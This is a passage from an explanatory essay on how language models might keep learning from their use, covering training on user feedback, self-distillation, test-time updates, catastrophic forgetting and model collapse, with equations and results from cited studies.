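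Jin and colleagues tested both methods on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using an OpenAI model to compare Llama's answers to real requests with ChatGPT's original ones. Training on the rewritten answers raised Llama's win rate from 32.5 to 52.0 percent. Training on answers regenerated without using the user's correction or the first attempt raised it to 46.3 percent, so only about 6 of the 19.5 points came from what users had said. Similarly, on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of following general instructions, the method with user descriptions scored 77.9 percent and the same kind of training without them scored 77.0. The descriptions made a clearer difference to how well answers suited the individual user.

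Filtering mattered more than any of this. Jin and colleagues gained 2.5 points on real requests when they kept every rewritten answer, and 23.4 points when they kept only those that a reward model rated highly. The reward model had learned from human preferences collected elsewhere, so part of the improvement credited to conversations presumably came from that older data.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, dispense with both the rewriting and the reward model. They start from the observation that a model often knows how to fix its answer once it has read the user's complaint. In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model writes "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted YES or NO only. Training then works as follows:

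1. The model computes the probability of each token of its original answer, given the conversation up to that point.
2. It computes the same probabilities again with the user's objection added to the prompt.
3. Training makes a token more probable if its probability rose in step 2, and less probable if it fell.

For token $y_i$ in an answer to conversation $x$, with the user's next message $o$, the advantage is

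$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

where $y_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it. Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.5 at first and 0.01 once the model had seen the objection. Its advantage is about −3.9, so the model learns to stop after "YES". If the user had changed the subject instead, the two probabilities would be almost equal and the model would learn next to nothing. The method thus gives feedback on every token, whereas a verifier gives one verdict for the whole answer.

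Training on 14,000 WildChat conversations that an earlier project had selected because they contained feedback improved Qwen3-8B on all five benchmarks, though by no more than 2.6 points on any. With 14,000 conversations chosen at random, the model gained less on instruction following and lost 0.6 points on difficult mathematics and coding prompts. The smaller Qwen3-4B rose from 37.9 to 46.1 percent on AlpacaEval, but supervised finetuning to imitate the answers in the same conversations lowered its score to 18.9 percent. Many of those answers had come from older models and had dissatisfied their users. The conversations therefore helped only when training also used the users' reactions.

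Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested whether those reactions contain anything a model couldn't have worked out alone. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, they had models revise faulty answers with and without the user's feedback. In real conversations, feedback raised the share of problems that the larger model fixed from 70 to 89 percent, and the smaller model's share from 26 to 53 percent. A model judged whether each problem had been fixed, and its judgments on these conversations agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. Agreement was much better on errors that the researchers had inserted, where feedback raised the larger model's repair rate from 86.3 to 95.6 percent and the smaller model's from 42.7 to 77.9 percent.

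Model judges often missed the benefit. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the real cases where the larger model had fixed the problem only with feedback, and had a stronger model judge which revision was better. It chose the corrected one only 34 percent of the time. This is a problem for the kind of filtering that Jin and colleagues found essential, because a reward model may discard the corrections that the model most needs. But some filtering is unavoidable, because only about 48 percent of the complaints they extracted applied to everyone who might ask the same question. For example, a user who asks for a vegan version of a pasta recipe hasn't shown that the original recipe was bad.

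Polite users create another problem. In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) finetuned small models every night on the attempts that a judge had accepted during the day. One judge, a separate model that read the reactions of simulated shoppers, mistook polite resignation for approval, and three of its five runs collapsed. An improved judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict, which kept four of five runs close to the best achievable result for two weeks. It failed in a customer-service test because customers couldn't see whether the agent had done what it promised. The judge read their reactions correctly, but 80 percent of the attempts it accepted were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent.

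### Whether experience has to reach the weights

All these methods change the model's weights. Researchers and companies disagree about whether that is necessary, or whether a model could learn a job just as well from a record of its experience kept in its context.

In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on the Dwarkesh Podcast, argues for changing a model's weights. He thinks models have been slower to learn to operate ordinary computer programs than to write code because they need to repeat tasks from the same starting point. Amazon, for example, would detect and block a thousand agents testing the same checkout. A copy of the website would avoid that problem, but nobody can rerun a court case or the founding of a company a thousand times. A model would have to learn such work from a few real attempts.

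The evidence from computer use is weaker than he suggests. In a February 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalled that scores on one computer-use benchmark had risen from about 15 percent to between 65 and 70 percent in 15 months. But the argument about court cases and companies doesn't depend on that example.

Patel accepts that models learn quickly from their context, but objects that the context takes up far too much memory to hold years of experience from many users. Llama 3 70B needs 320 kilobytes of working memory for each token in its context, while its weights take up only 0.075 bits per training token, about 35 million times less. He argues that this compression also helps a model generalize, since it has to keep the lesson and drop the details. He thinks notes are no substitute for training the weights. If a series of beginners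 each tried the saxophone once and left written advice for the next, none of them would play well at the first attempt.

He also concedes that changing the weights usually takes a great deal of data, which is why the Tab model learns the same thing from all its users instead of adapting to each one. His preferred remedy is to train the model to make the predictions it would have made with a whole session in its context. This is essentially the method of Kleine Buening and colleagues, applied to days of work instead of one message. They found that a model could adapt quickly to an individual. After 50 interactions with a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original's more than 85 percent of the time, though such a preference is much simpler to learn than a job.

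Amodei gave the opposing view in the same interview. He said that a new engineer may need six months to understand a company's code, whereas a coding agent can read it into its context and start work. He added that a million tokens amounts to days or weeks of human reading, and that making contexts longer is an engineering problem, not a research problem. He thought that pretraining, reinforcement learning and learning in context might together be enough for models to do most valuable work. Patel replied that code is unusual because it records most of what a newcomer needs to know, while a video editor's sense of what an audience likes is not written down anywhere.

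*Prosaic Continual Learning* describes how an agent could learn continually by keeping written records. After each task, the agent writes a few short notes that stay in its context, and longer documentation to look up when needed. Suppose the context holds a million tokens and a task needs half of it. If the agent does ten tasks a day and writes 1,000 tokens of notes on each, the other half fills up in 50 days. If it writes only 1,000 tokens a day in total, that space lasts 500 days. By then the developer will have released a better model, which can take over the notes and condense them. Developers could also train models to write good notes by rewarding notes that help later copies of the model and penalizing length.

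Zhang and colleagues found that their website explorers' notes became useful only after training, which supports this proposal. Written notes also have practical advantages. A company can read them, correct them, and give them to a different model, whereas finetuning for one customer has to be repeated whenever a new model comes out. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, goes further in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, arguing that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the path AI is on.

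The reply is strongest for facts. A note that `invoice.py` divides by 100 is all the shop's agent needs, and finetuning would be a clumsy way to store it. The reply is weaker for skills that people can't put into words. *Prosaic Continual Learning* also leaves any gain in general ability to the next generation of models, and training that generation changes weights. The loop requires only that records of use be valuable for training a model's successor, which could be true even if notes make it unnecessary to update the model for each customer.

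The laboratories have not committed to either answer. Amodei said that Anthropic was also working on models that keep learning on the job, and that it had a good chance of succeeding within one or two years. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted somebody would solve the problem satisfactorily in 2026. In September 2026, researchers still described it as unsolved. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) asked what technical obstacle might keep AI from transforming the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of Zyphra named a lasting gap between training environments and reality, combined with a failure to solve continual learning. He thought that outcome unlikely because reinforcement learning already generalizes to some extent.

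### Permission to use the data

A company can train only on the records that its users and customers let it use. Under the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published in 2025, each could train on consumers' conversations unless the user opted out in the settings. By default, they did not train on data from their business products or paid APIs. Companies revise such terms often, but this division helps explain why they have plenty of consumer chats to train on and mostly cannot use the long, commercially important tasks that agents do for businesses.

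Businesses have good reason to refuse to let developers train on their data. A firm's source code or pricing may be among its main assets, and its competitors may use the same finetuned weights. Withdrawing consent later doesn't fully solve the problem, because a developer can easily delete a stored conversation but has no comparably simple way to remove its effect on a model that has already trained on it.

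The Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026) describes how the AI business might change if models improved mainly through use. Patel expects laboratories to offer discounts to companies that allow training on their sessions, especially for difficult work, and perhaps to withhold the best models from those that refuse. A model that had spent months learning a company's business would be hard to replace, so its developer could charge more for it. Laboratories would also want to release their best models sooner, to start learning from users' experience. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it publicly until June. Under such a system, that delay would mean four months without experience from public users.

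Some developers are looking for ways to learn from use without pooling everyone's data. Kongsilp's small models could train on a phone or laptop, so that conversations never leave the device. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations, and Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning* describes Engram, a company that wants to build a team's knowledge into a model's weights. But separate weights are expensive to run. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek-V3 uses its hardware efficiently only when it produces more than 2,400 pieces of text at once. A large company might generate that much traffic, but for one person, a fully separate copy could use more than a hundred times as much computation per answer.

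Separating data by user also loses some of the benefit of learning from use. Jin and colleagues trained one model on conversations from 1,268 users and another on a similar amount of data from only 10, and the model trained on data from more users performed better.

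## When to change the weights, and how not to forget

A developer that trains a model on records of its use must choose when to update the weights. It can save the records for the next release, update the running model every few hours, or change the weights during a single task and discard the changes afterwards.

Training between releases is the most cautious choice. The developer has weeks to filter the records, mix them with other data and test the result. It can also start again from the pretrained model, as DeepSeek did for R1, so that flaws in the last version's weights carry over only if they also appear in the text it generated. But fixes are slow to arrive, so if the online shop's agent breaks invoices, it may keep doing so for months. Many of the records will also come from an older version of the model than the one being trained.

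Frequent updates, as at Cursor, cut the delay to hours and keep the data on-policy. But they leave little time for testing, and small losses can add up. A company that releases a version every five hours makes about 34 releases a week. If each one lost 0.1 points on an ability that nobody was measuring, the week's loss would be 3.4 points.

An update that is discarded after one task can't permanently damage the model, and it can fit the weights to one customer's code without affecting other customers. But the user has to wait while the model trains, and the next task starts from the old weights. If the customer agrees, the developer can still keep the record of the task to train a later release.

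### A model that writes its own training text

Raw text is often a poor way to teach a model facts. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to turn a passage into better training text, which they call a self-edit. One round of their method, SEAL, works as follows:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five self-edits, each a list of statements that follow from the passage.
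2. For each self-edit, software finetunes a copy of the model on it, using an adapter (a small set of added weights).
3. The copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Its accuracy is the self-edit's score.
4. After doing this for 50 passages, the software keeps the best self-edit for each and finetunes the model to write more like them.

The website explorers earned rewards for their notes in a similar way, but the notes stayed in the context, whereas a self-edit changes the weights.

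After two rounds with Qwen2.5-7B, Zweiger and colleagues tested the model on 974 questions about 200 new passages. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when the model learned the passages one at a time, starting afresh for each, and when it learned all 200 together.

| Training text | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
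| The passage and the untrained model's statements | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's statements | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and SEAL's statements | 47.0 | 43.8 |

SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 on single passages is about seven questions, too few to mean much. Its 7.3-point lead over the untrained model's statements is more convincing. The data-processing inequality doesn't rule out these gains, because the facts come from the passages and the model only has to put them in a form it can learn from.

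Zweiger and colleagues also tried SEAL on ARC, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids. Here the self-edit is a list of training settings, such as whether to add rotated copies of the examples and how fast to train. Llama-3.2-1B practiced on 11 puzzles and then wrote five self-edits for each of eight others. Of these 40 self-edits, 29 (72.5 percent) led to the right answer, compared with 20 percent before the practice. The model solved none of the puzzles when it only saw the examples in its context. With settings designed by people, it solved all eight, because Zweiger and colleagues had picked puzzles that this kind of training could solve. The model learned to choose sensible settings for such puzzles, but this doesn't show that it is good at ARC.

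The method takes a lot of computation. Scoring a self-edit requires finetuning and testing a model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds, whereas comparing a mathematical answer with a key is almost instant. With three repeats per self-edit, one round needed 750 of these runs and took about six hours on two H100 GPUs. Each passage also needs questions with known answers, which most documents don't have.

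SEAL doesn't prevent forgetting either. When the model learned eight passages in a row, its accuracy on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it never collapsed. Eight passages is very few for a model that is supposed to keep learning from use.

### Updates for a single task

Forgetting matters less if the weights go back to their old values after each task. *Self-Improving LLM Agents at Test-Time* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2025) tested this on requests that an agent has to answer with the right tool call. If the model's top two actions are close in probability, it writes one similar request with an answer, trains an adapter on that example, and handles the original request. The software then restores the old weights.

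The average accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters on four benchmarks rose from 54.7 to 60.1 percent. On one benchmark, its answers to 190 requests were uncertain, so it trained on 190 examples. It scored 72.4 percent, compared with 70.2 percent after ordinary finetuning on about 13,000 examples. Much of the four-benchmark gain doesn't require training. Taking the most common of five answers raised the average to 58.1 percent. Acikgoz and colleagues acknowledge that the method can only bring out what the model has already learned, because nobody checks the examples it writes.

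A long task gives a model more to learn from. *No Time Like the Present* (Wang, Hao et al., 2026) updated an agent's adapter after every five steps, using text from the attempt in progress, and reset it at the end. The text was the agent's latest reasoning and command, the environment's latest response, or a summary of the attempt so far. An agent that is stuck can repeat itself, train on the repetition, and become more likely to repeat itself again, so the method gives repeated text less weight. If a sequence of three tokens has appeared $f$ times in earlier updates, its tokens get a weight of $1/(1+f)$, with a minimum of 0.05.

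With this correction, Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in text form, rose from 50.7 to 55.7 percent, compared with 53.1 percent without the correction. Qwen3.5-27B improved from 57.8 to 62.7 percent on the software problems in SWE-bench Lite. Updates made the ALFWorld runs take 1.9 times as long. A 4-billion-parameter model that solved only 1.9 percent of the ALFWorld tasks still solved fewer than 6 percent with updates, so the method seems to keep a capable agent on track without teaching it much.

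Wang and colleagues also put the summaries into Qwen3.5-9B's context instead of training on them. The model's success rate was 49.3 percent with the summaries in context and 54.3 percent after training on them. This is modest evidence that notes in the context can't always replace a change to the weights.

### Rewards from a majority vote

Test-time reinforcement learning trains a model on a whole set of new questions without an answer key. In *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the model answers each question 64 times, and the most common answer serves as the key. GRPO then rewards each answer that matches the key. Developers can keep or discard the resulting weights.

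Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved from 12.9 to 40.2 percent on AIME 2024 by training on the majority vote among its own answers. It made 80 passes through the problems, or about 5,000 attempts at each. Training on one benchmark also improved its scores on others, so it wasn't just memorizing answers. The final model can score higher than the original majority vote because the vote gets more accurate as the model improves. On another competition set, a smaller model's average score ended more than 20 points above its original majority-vote score.

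Zuo and colleagues were surprised that the method worked on AIME, where the vote was right on only 37 percent of problems at the start. They attribute this to "lucky hits", in which an answer gets the correct reward even though the vote is wrong. Suppose the correct answer is 204, and the 64 attempts include 10 answers of 150, three of 204 and 51 scattered wrong answers. The vote picks 150, which is wrong, but the 51 scattered answers still correctly get a reward of 0. Counting individual rewards this way, 92 percent were correct on AIME at the start.

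That explanation seems incomplete. In this example, every positive reward goes to a wrong answer, and GRPO makes 150 more probable and 204 less probable. The zero rewards correctly given to other wrong answers can't fix that. The improvement more likely comes from the problems where the vote was right, and carries over to the rest. Over many rounds, a popular wrong answer can gain an ever larger share of the vote, as *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates.

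Part of the gain may also have come from learning to state an answer and stop, rather than from better mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B scored 25.9 percent on the easiest of five levels of problems and 36.3 percent on the middle level, which suggests that something other than difficulty was lowering its scores. After training, it scored 71.2 percent on the easiest level, and its answers there shrank from about 2,300 tokens to about 600. Other models gained less on AIME, with Llama-3.1-8B rising from 4.6 to 10.0 percent and Mistral-Nemo falling from 0.8 percent to zero.

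### Why new training erases old abilities

The same weights serve everything a model can do, so a change made for one task affects the others. Let $g_{\text{new}}$ be the gradient of the loss on the new data and $g_{\text{old}}$ the gradient of the loss on some older task. A training step of size $\eta$ on the new data changes the old loss to approximately

$$L_{\text{old}}(\Theta - \eta\, g_{\text{new}}) \approx L_{\text{old}}(\Theta) - \eta\; g_{\text{old}} \cdot g_{\text{new}}$$

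If the two gradients point in similar directions, their dot product is positive and the old task improves too. If they conflict, the dot product is negative and the old loss rises. The algorithm never computes $g_{\text{old}}$, so it can take thousands of steps that raise the old loss. The resulting decline in earlier abilities is called catastrophic forgetting.

Forgetting can be severe even after a small amount of finetuning. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) finetuned Qwen2.5-7B to imitate GPT-4o's answers to chemistry questions. Qwen's chemistry score rose from 32.1 to 66.2 percent, but its score on an instruction-following test fell from 74.3 to 35.3 percent.

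The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old data into the new so that $g_{\text{old}}$ becomes part of each step. DeepSeek's 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks probably had this effect in R1. Replay takes extra computation and requires the old data. A company may have had to delete that data, or may never have had it if it uses someone else's model. A developer without the old data can instead train the finetuned model to match the original model's predictions on general prompts. In the chemistry experiment, this recovered a little over half of the average loss on older tasks.

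Another approach is to change fewer weights. The usual adapter leaves a weight matrix $W$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving $W + BA$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 32 has about 262,000, or 1.6 percent as many. Removing the adapter restores the original model, so adapters suit updates that last one task. While an adapter is in place, though, it affects every input. SEAL trained adapters on its self-edits, and the model still forgot earlier passages.

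Sparse memory updates are more selective. They require a model with a large table of learned entries, only a few of which are used for each token. Developers train only the entries that the new data uses often and other text uses rarely, so most other inputs don't use the changed weights. The method depends on identifying those entries correctly, but a skill that many tasks share may not have entries of its own.

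### Why a model's own answers do less damage

Training data also affects how much a model forgets. *RL's Razor* compared GRPO with imitation on mathematics, science questions, tool use and a robot task. Scores on unrelated benchmarks hardly changed as the model learned with GRPO but fell with imitation, even when both methods reached the same score on the new task.

The proposed explanation is that most tasks have many good solutions, and that training on a model's own answers leads to one close to its existing behavior. The usual measure of this distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

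$$D(\pi_{\text{new}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{old}}) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{new}}(y)\, \log \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

In the geometry example, the original model solves the problem by algebra in 4 percent of its attempts and by a diagram in 1 percent. A model that always succeeds and keeps the same mix of methods is at a distance of $\log 20$, or 3.0, from the original model. A model that has copied a textbook and always draws a diagram also succeeds every time, but it is further away, at $\log 100$, or 4.6. *RL's Razor* proves that keeping only a model's correct answers gives the closest distribution that always succeeds.

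Its evidence that distance matters comes mainly from a small image-recognition network. The distance on the new task accounted for 93 percent of the variation in forgetting, or 96 percent with the two models swapped in the formula, while the size of the change in the weights accounted for at most 58 percent. In language models, the swapped version accounted for 71 percent. When the small network was trained to imitate labels chosen to be as close as possible to its existing behavior, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning's advantage seems to come more from the data it trains on than from the algorithm.

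Learning from failures, by contrast, made little difference to forgetting. Training on fresh correct answers alone protected old abilities about as well as GRPO did, while a method that used another model's wrong answers caused about as much forgetting as imitation.

The model does have to keep generating new answers as it trains. In *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), models with up to 8 billion parameters generated answers once and were finetuned on the correct ones. For similar gains, they forgot much more than models trained with GRPO. Generating new answers at the start of each epoch greatly reduced the forgetting. This can be consistent with the proof, because the first batch of correct answers comes from the closest distribution but is only a sample of it. Good scores usually required a high learning rate, which may have pushed the models past that distribution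 and towards the particular answers in the sample.

Chen and colleagues' result is also indirect evidence against training for a long time on one old batch. It isn't evidence against waiting until the next release to update the weights, because a developer with problems and a verifier can generate fresh answers at any time. But to get fresh reactions from users, a developer has to release each new version first, as Cursor does.

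### A model as its own teacher

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, but developers often have only examples of good work. Self-distillation lets a model learn from examples while training on its own answers. One copy of the model, the teacher, has helpful material in its context that another copy, the student, lacks. Kleine Buening and colleagues use a user's complaint as this material, and Shenfeld and colleagues use an expert's answer $c$. The student answers a question $x$, and training moves its probabilities for each next token towards the teacher's, which reduces the distance $D(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x, c))$.

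In the online shop, $c$ might be a programmer's repair of the invoice. The student would attempt its own repair without seeing $c$. The teacher, which sees $c$, would favor checking `invoice.py` when the student was about to edit only the cart. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) instead gives the teacher feedback from the environment, such as error messages.

The method works only if the teacher is better than the student but not too different from it. On a set of tool-use problems, Qwen2.5-7B solved 42 percent alone and all of them with an expert's answer in its context. Adding the answer changed the model's behavior less than finetuning it to imitate the experts did, with a distance from the original model of 0.68 compared with 1.26.

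The next table shows results for three tasks that Shenfeld and colleagues taught separately. Each cell gives the score on the new task, then the average score on six older benchmarks.

| | Chemistry questions | Tool use | Medical questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 32.1 / 65.5 | 42.9 / 65.5 | 30.1 / 65.5 |
| Imitation | 66.2 / 53.4 | 63.2 / 56.0 | 35.5 / 60.2 |
| Self-distillation | 70.2 / 64.5 | 70.6 / 65.4 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

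Self-distillation learned more than imitation on every task and forgot very little. It also raised pass@k for every $k$ up to 128, so it did more than make the model's existing solutions more frequent. (The expert answers came from outside the model, so this doesn't contradict Yue and colleagues.)

Self-distillation can also teach facts. Shenfeld and colleagues tested this with articles about natural disasters that happened after the model's training data ended. Training on the articles themselves gave 9 percent fully correct answers, training to imitate answers to questions about the articles gave 80 percent, and self-distillation gave 89 percent. The original model scored 91 percent when it had the right article in its context. On questions that depended only indirectly on the articles, self-distillation scored 98 percent and imitation scored 80 percent.

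This works well only when the student writes the answers. The student learned less when Shenfeld and colleagues trained it on answers written by the same teacher. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* found the same on programming problems, where training on the teacher's successful answers also caused more forgetting. That paper's on-policy method balanced learning and forgetting better than GRPO.

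Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as imitation and four times as long. Its results also depend on how well the model learns from its context. Self-distillation did worse than imitation with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better with 7 billion parameters and 7 points better with 14 billion. Students sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text", although they were given no text. Training became unstable when the teacher used the student's latest weights, because small random changes fed back into the next update, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a slowly moving average of the student's weights for the teacher.

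*iSDFT* (2026) objects that the method trains the student to match the teacher fully, which favors learning new skills over keeping old ones. It argues that the student should move toward the teacher without being trained to match it completely.

### When one update follows another

A model that learns from use has to keep its skills through many updates. When Shenfeld and colleagues taught one model chemistry, tool use and medicine in turn, it kept each skill while learning the next if trained by self-distillation, but with imitation each skill declined as soon as training moved on.

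Reinforcement learning has done less well on a broader test than this short sequence of three skills. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained models on a series of varied reasoning tasks with images and found that standard reinforcement learning still caused catastrophic forgetting. GRPO's penalty for moving away from a reference model didn't prevent it, because the algorithm measures that distance on the current task, while the damage is to behavior on earlier ones. Their alternative limits changes in behavior on earlier tasks without replaying the old data, and it reduced forgetting at all three model sizes they tried. Distance on the new task may therefore predict forgetting well after one update but poorly after several.

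*Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) describes how a model can forget problems that are still in its training set, even when the set is fixed and the task doesn't change. With GRPO, a problem stops affecting the weights once every attempt at it succeeds. Training on other problems can then erode the solution until the model starts to fail, and only then does the problem affect the weights again. Putting old problems back into the training set is therefore not always enough with GRPO, whereas imitating a saved solution still affects the weights after the model has mastered the problem. The average score may not reveal this forgetting, because it stays the same if the model learns five problems and forgets five others.

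## Whether repeated self-training degrades a model

Besides forgetting older tasks, a model can get worse at a task that never changes if it trains each round on the previous round's uncurated output and learns the errors in it. This is called model collapse, and it is probably the best-known objection to the fifth premise of Plaat and colleagues, that developers can keep improving the model by repeating the cycle.

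### Refitting a bell curve

Collapse doesn't require a neural network. Suppose people's heights follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. A program measures $n$ people and fits a normal distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and variance that make the measurements most probable. It then discards the measurements, draws $n$ new heights from the fitted distribution, and fits again. The fitted variance is

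$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\mu)^2 - (\bar{x}-\mu)^2$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the average of the sample. The first term on the right averages $\sigma^2$ and the second averages $\sigma^2/n$, so the expected variance after one round is $(1-1/n)\,\sigma^2$. After $t$ rounds it is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{t}\sigma^2 \approx e^{-t/n}\,\sigma^2$$

With 100 people per round, about 37 percent of the variance is left after 100 rounds and less than 1 percent after 500. In *Lost in Retraining*, Jangjoo, Marsili and Roudi (2025) find the same rate of decay in a simple model of magnetic spins and prove that a whole family of distributions loses variety this way under maximum likelihood.

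Dividing by $n-1$ instead of $n$ makes the variance estimate correct on average, but Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each round multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, and a long product of such factors usually shrinks. For example, a rise of 50 percent followed by a fall of 50 percent leaves 75 percent of the original value. The fitted mean also shifts from round to round. With maximum likelihood, the expected square of its total shift over all rounds is $\sigma^2$, so the fitted distribution narrows to a single height that is typically about one standard deviation from the true mean.

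A model's answers to factual questions can drift in a similar way. The model in the earlier example dated a village bridge to 1931 in 70 percent of its answers and to 1937 in the rest. If it retrains on a thousand of its answers each round, 712 of them might say 1931 in one round and 731 in the next. The share of 1931 answers drifts until it reaches 0 or 100 percent, and then it can't change again. It has a 70 percent chance of ending at 100 percent, so retraining makes the model certain but no more likely to be right.

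This drift is slow. With a thousand answers per round, one of the dates would take about 1,200 rounds on average to disappear. With a million heights per round, the normal distribution would lose only 0.01 percent of its variance in 100 rounds. Systematic errors degrade a model much faster. If the program drops the most extreme 5 percent of heights before each refit, only about 6 percent of the variance is left after ten rounds, however large the samples are. Developers often run language models with settings that have a similar effect by favoring likely tokens and excluding unlikely ones.

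### The experiment in Nature

In a Nature paper, Shumailov and colleagues finetuned a small Meta language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia articles. They then split the same articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. They trained the next model on that output and repeated the process up to a ninth generation.

Finetuning on real articles lowered the model's perplexity on such articles, which is the exponential of its loss, from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on model output, their perplexity on real articles was 20 to 28 points higher. When each generation also trained on a random 10 percent of the original text, performance degraded only slightly. Given a passage about church towers, a ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colors. Later models wrote more text that the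 original model rated as highly probable, but also some that the original would almost never have written.

The experiment shows that collapse can happen within a few generations, but its conditions made collapse more likely. Nobody filtered the output, and each generation's text replaced the previous generation's. The models also generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards unlikely text, much as the trimmed fit discards extreme heights.

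### Adding data instead of replacing them

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, object that developers don't usually throw old data away. Meta's corpora, for instance, grew from 1.4 trillion tokens for Llama 1 to 15 trillion for Llama 3. They compared replacing with accumulating in a linear model with $d$ inputs and noise of variance $\sigma^2$, which generates $T$ new data points in each round. If each batch replaces the last, the error after $n$ rounds is

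$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n$$

If the model trains on the original data and every later batch together, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \;\le\; \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The batch from round $i$ makes up only $1/i$ of the data, so its noise shifts the fit $1/i$ as much and adds $1/i^2$ as much to the squared error. The table gives the error as a multiple of its value after the first round.

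| Rounds | Replace the old data | Replace them with a larger synthetic set each round | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |
| No limit | Grows without limit | Grows without limit | 1.64 |

The middle column shows that size helps a lot but isn't enough on its own. Keeping all the data limits the damage, but the error still ends up 64 percent higher than it started, and more synthetic data never improves this model.

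Gerstgrasser and colleagues also pretrained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on short children's stories. Loss on test stories rose when each round's generated stories replaced the earlier ones, but stayed level or fell when they were added to the earlier ones. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so even the "real" data came from models. Accumulation worked less well for a model that generates pictures of faces. Its error kept rising, though slowly, and it stopped producing details such as glasses.

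### How much real data is enough

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, works out how quickly real text corrects a model that starts with errors. Suppose each training set mixes a share $1-\lambda$ of fresh human text with a share $\lambda$ of the latest model's output. If $P^*$ is the distribution of next tokens in human text and $P_t$ the model's distribution after $t$ rounds, then

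$$P_t - P^* = \lambda^{t}\,(P_0-P^*)$$

With 10 percent fresh text, the error falls to a tenth of its original size in about 22 rounds. The error still falls toward zero if the share of fresh text shrinks from round to round, provided that the shares add up to infinity, as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on do. If the share instead halves every round, starting from 1/2, about 29 percent of the initial error never goes away.

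Errors shrink far more slowly if developers keep all the old model output, because the earlier errors stay in the training pool. After $t$ rounds, the error has fallen roughly as $t^{-s}$, where $s$ is the share of human text in each round's additions. Cutting the error to a tenth of its initial size would take about 100 rounds if 50% of the additions were human text, and about 10 billion rounds if 10% were.

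This differs from the advice of Gerstgrasser and colleagues to keep everything because the two analyses concern different errors. Hardt assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit, so there is no sampling noise, and a model trained only on its own output would never change. Gerstgrasser and colleagues study how noise builds up from one batch to the next. A developer faces both problems and would do best to keep the human text while replacing old model output with new.

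Jangjoo and colleagues find that one outside data point per round can prevent total collapse in some simple models, even when the model generates a practically unlimited amount of data. With $m$ outside points per round, the long-run probability of parameters $\theta$ is proportional to $e^{-2mD(q\|\theta)}$, where $D(q\|\theta)$ is the KL divergence between the true distribution $q$ and the model's. With only one point, the model keeps some variety, but its distribution can still be far from $q$.

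*ForTIFAI* (Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2025; published in npj Artificial Intelligence in 2026) used a harsher test. Each of six stages added a fixed amount of human text, but the latest model also rewrote everything from earlier stages, so the older human text didn't survive intact. Models with about a billion parameters still collapsed. The proposed remedy, truncated cross-entropy, ignores any token to which the model already gives a probability above a threshold such as 0.9. Training then concentrates on less predictable tokens, and the models could be trained on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing. The threshold must be chosen carefully, because the variance exploded when it was too low in a version of the experiment that used a bell curve.

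### Confidence can rise while accuracy holds

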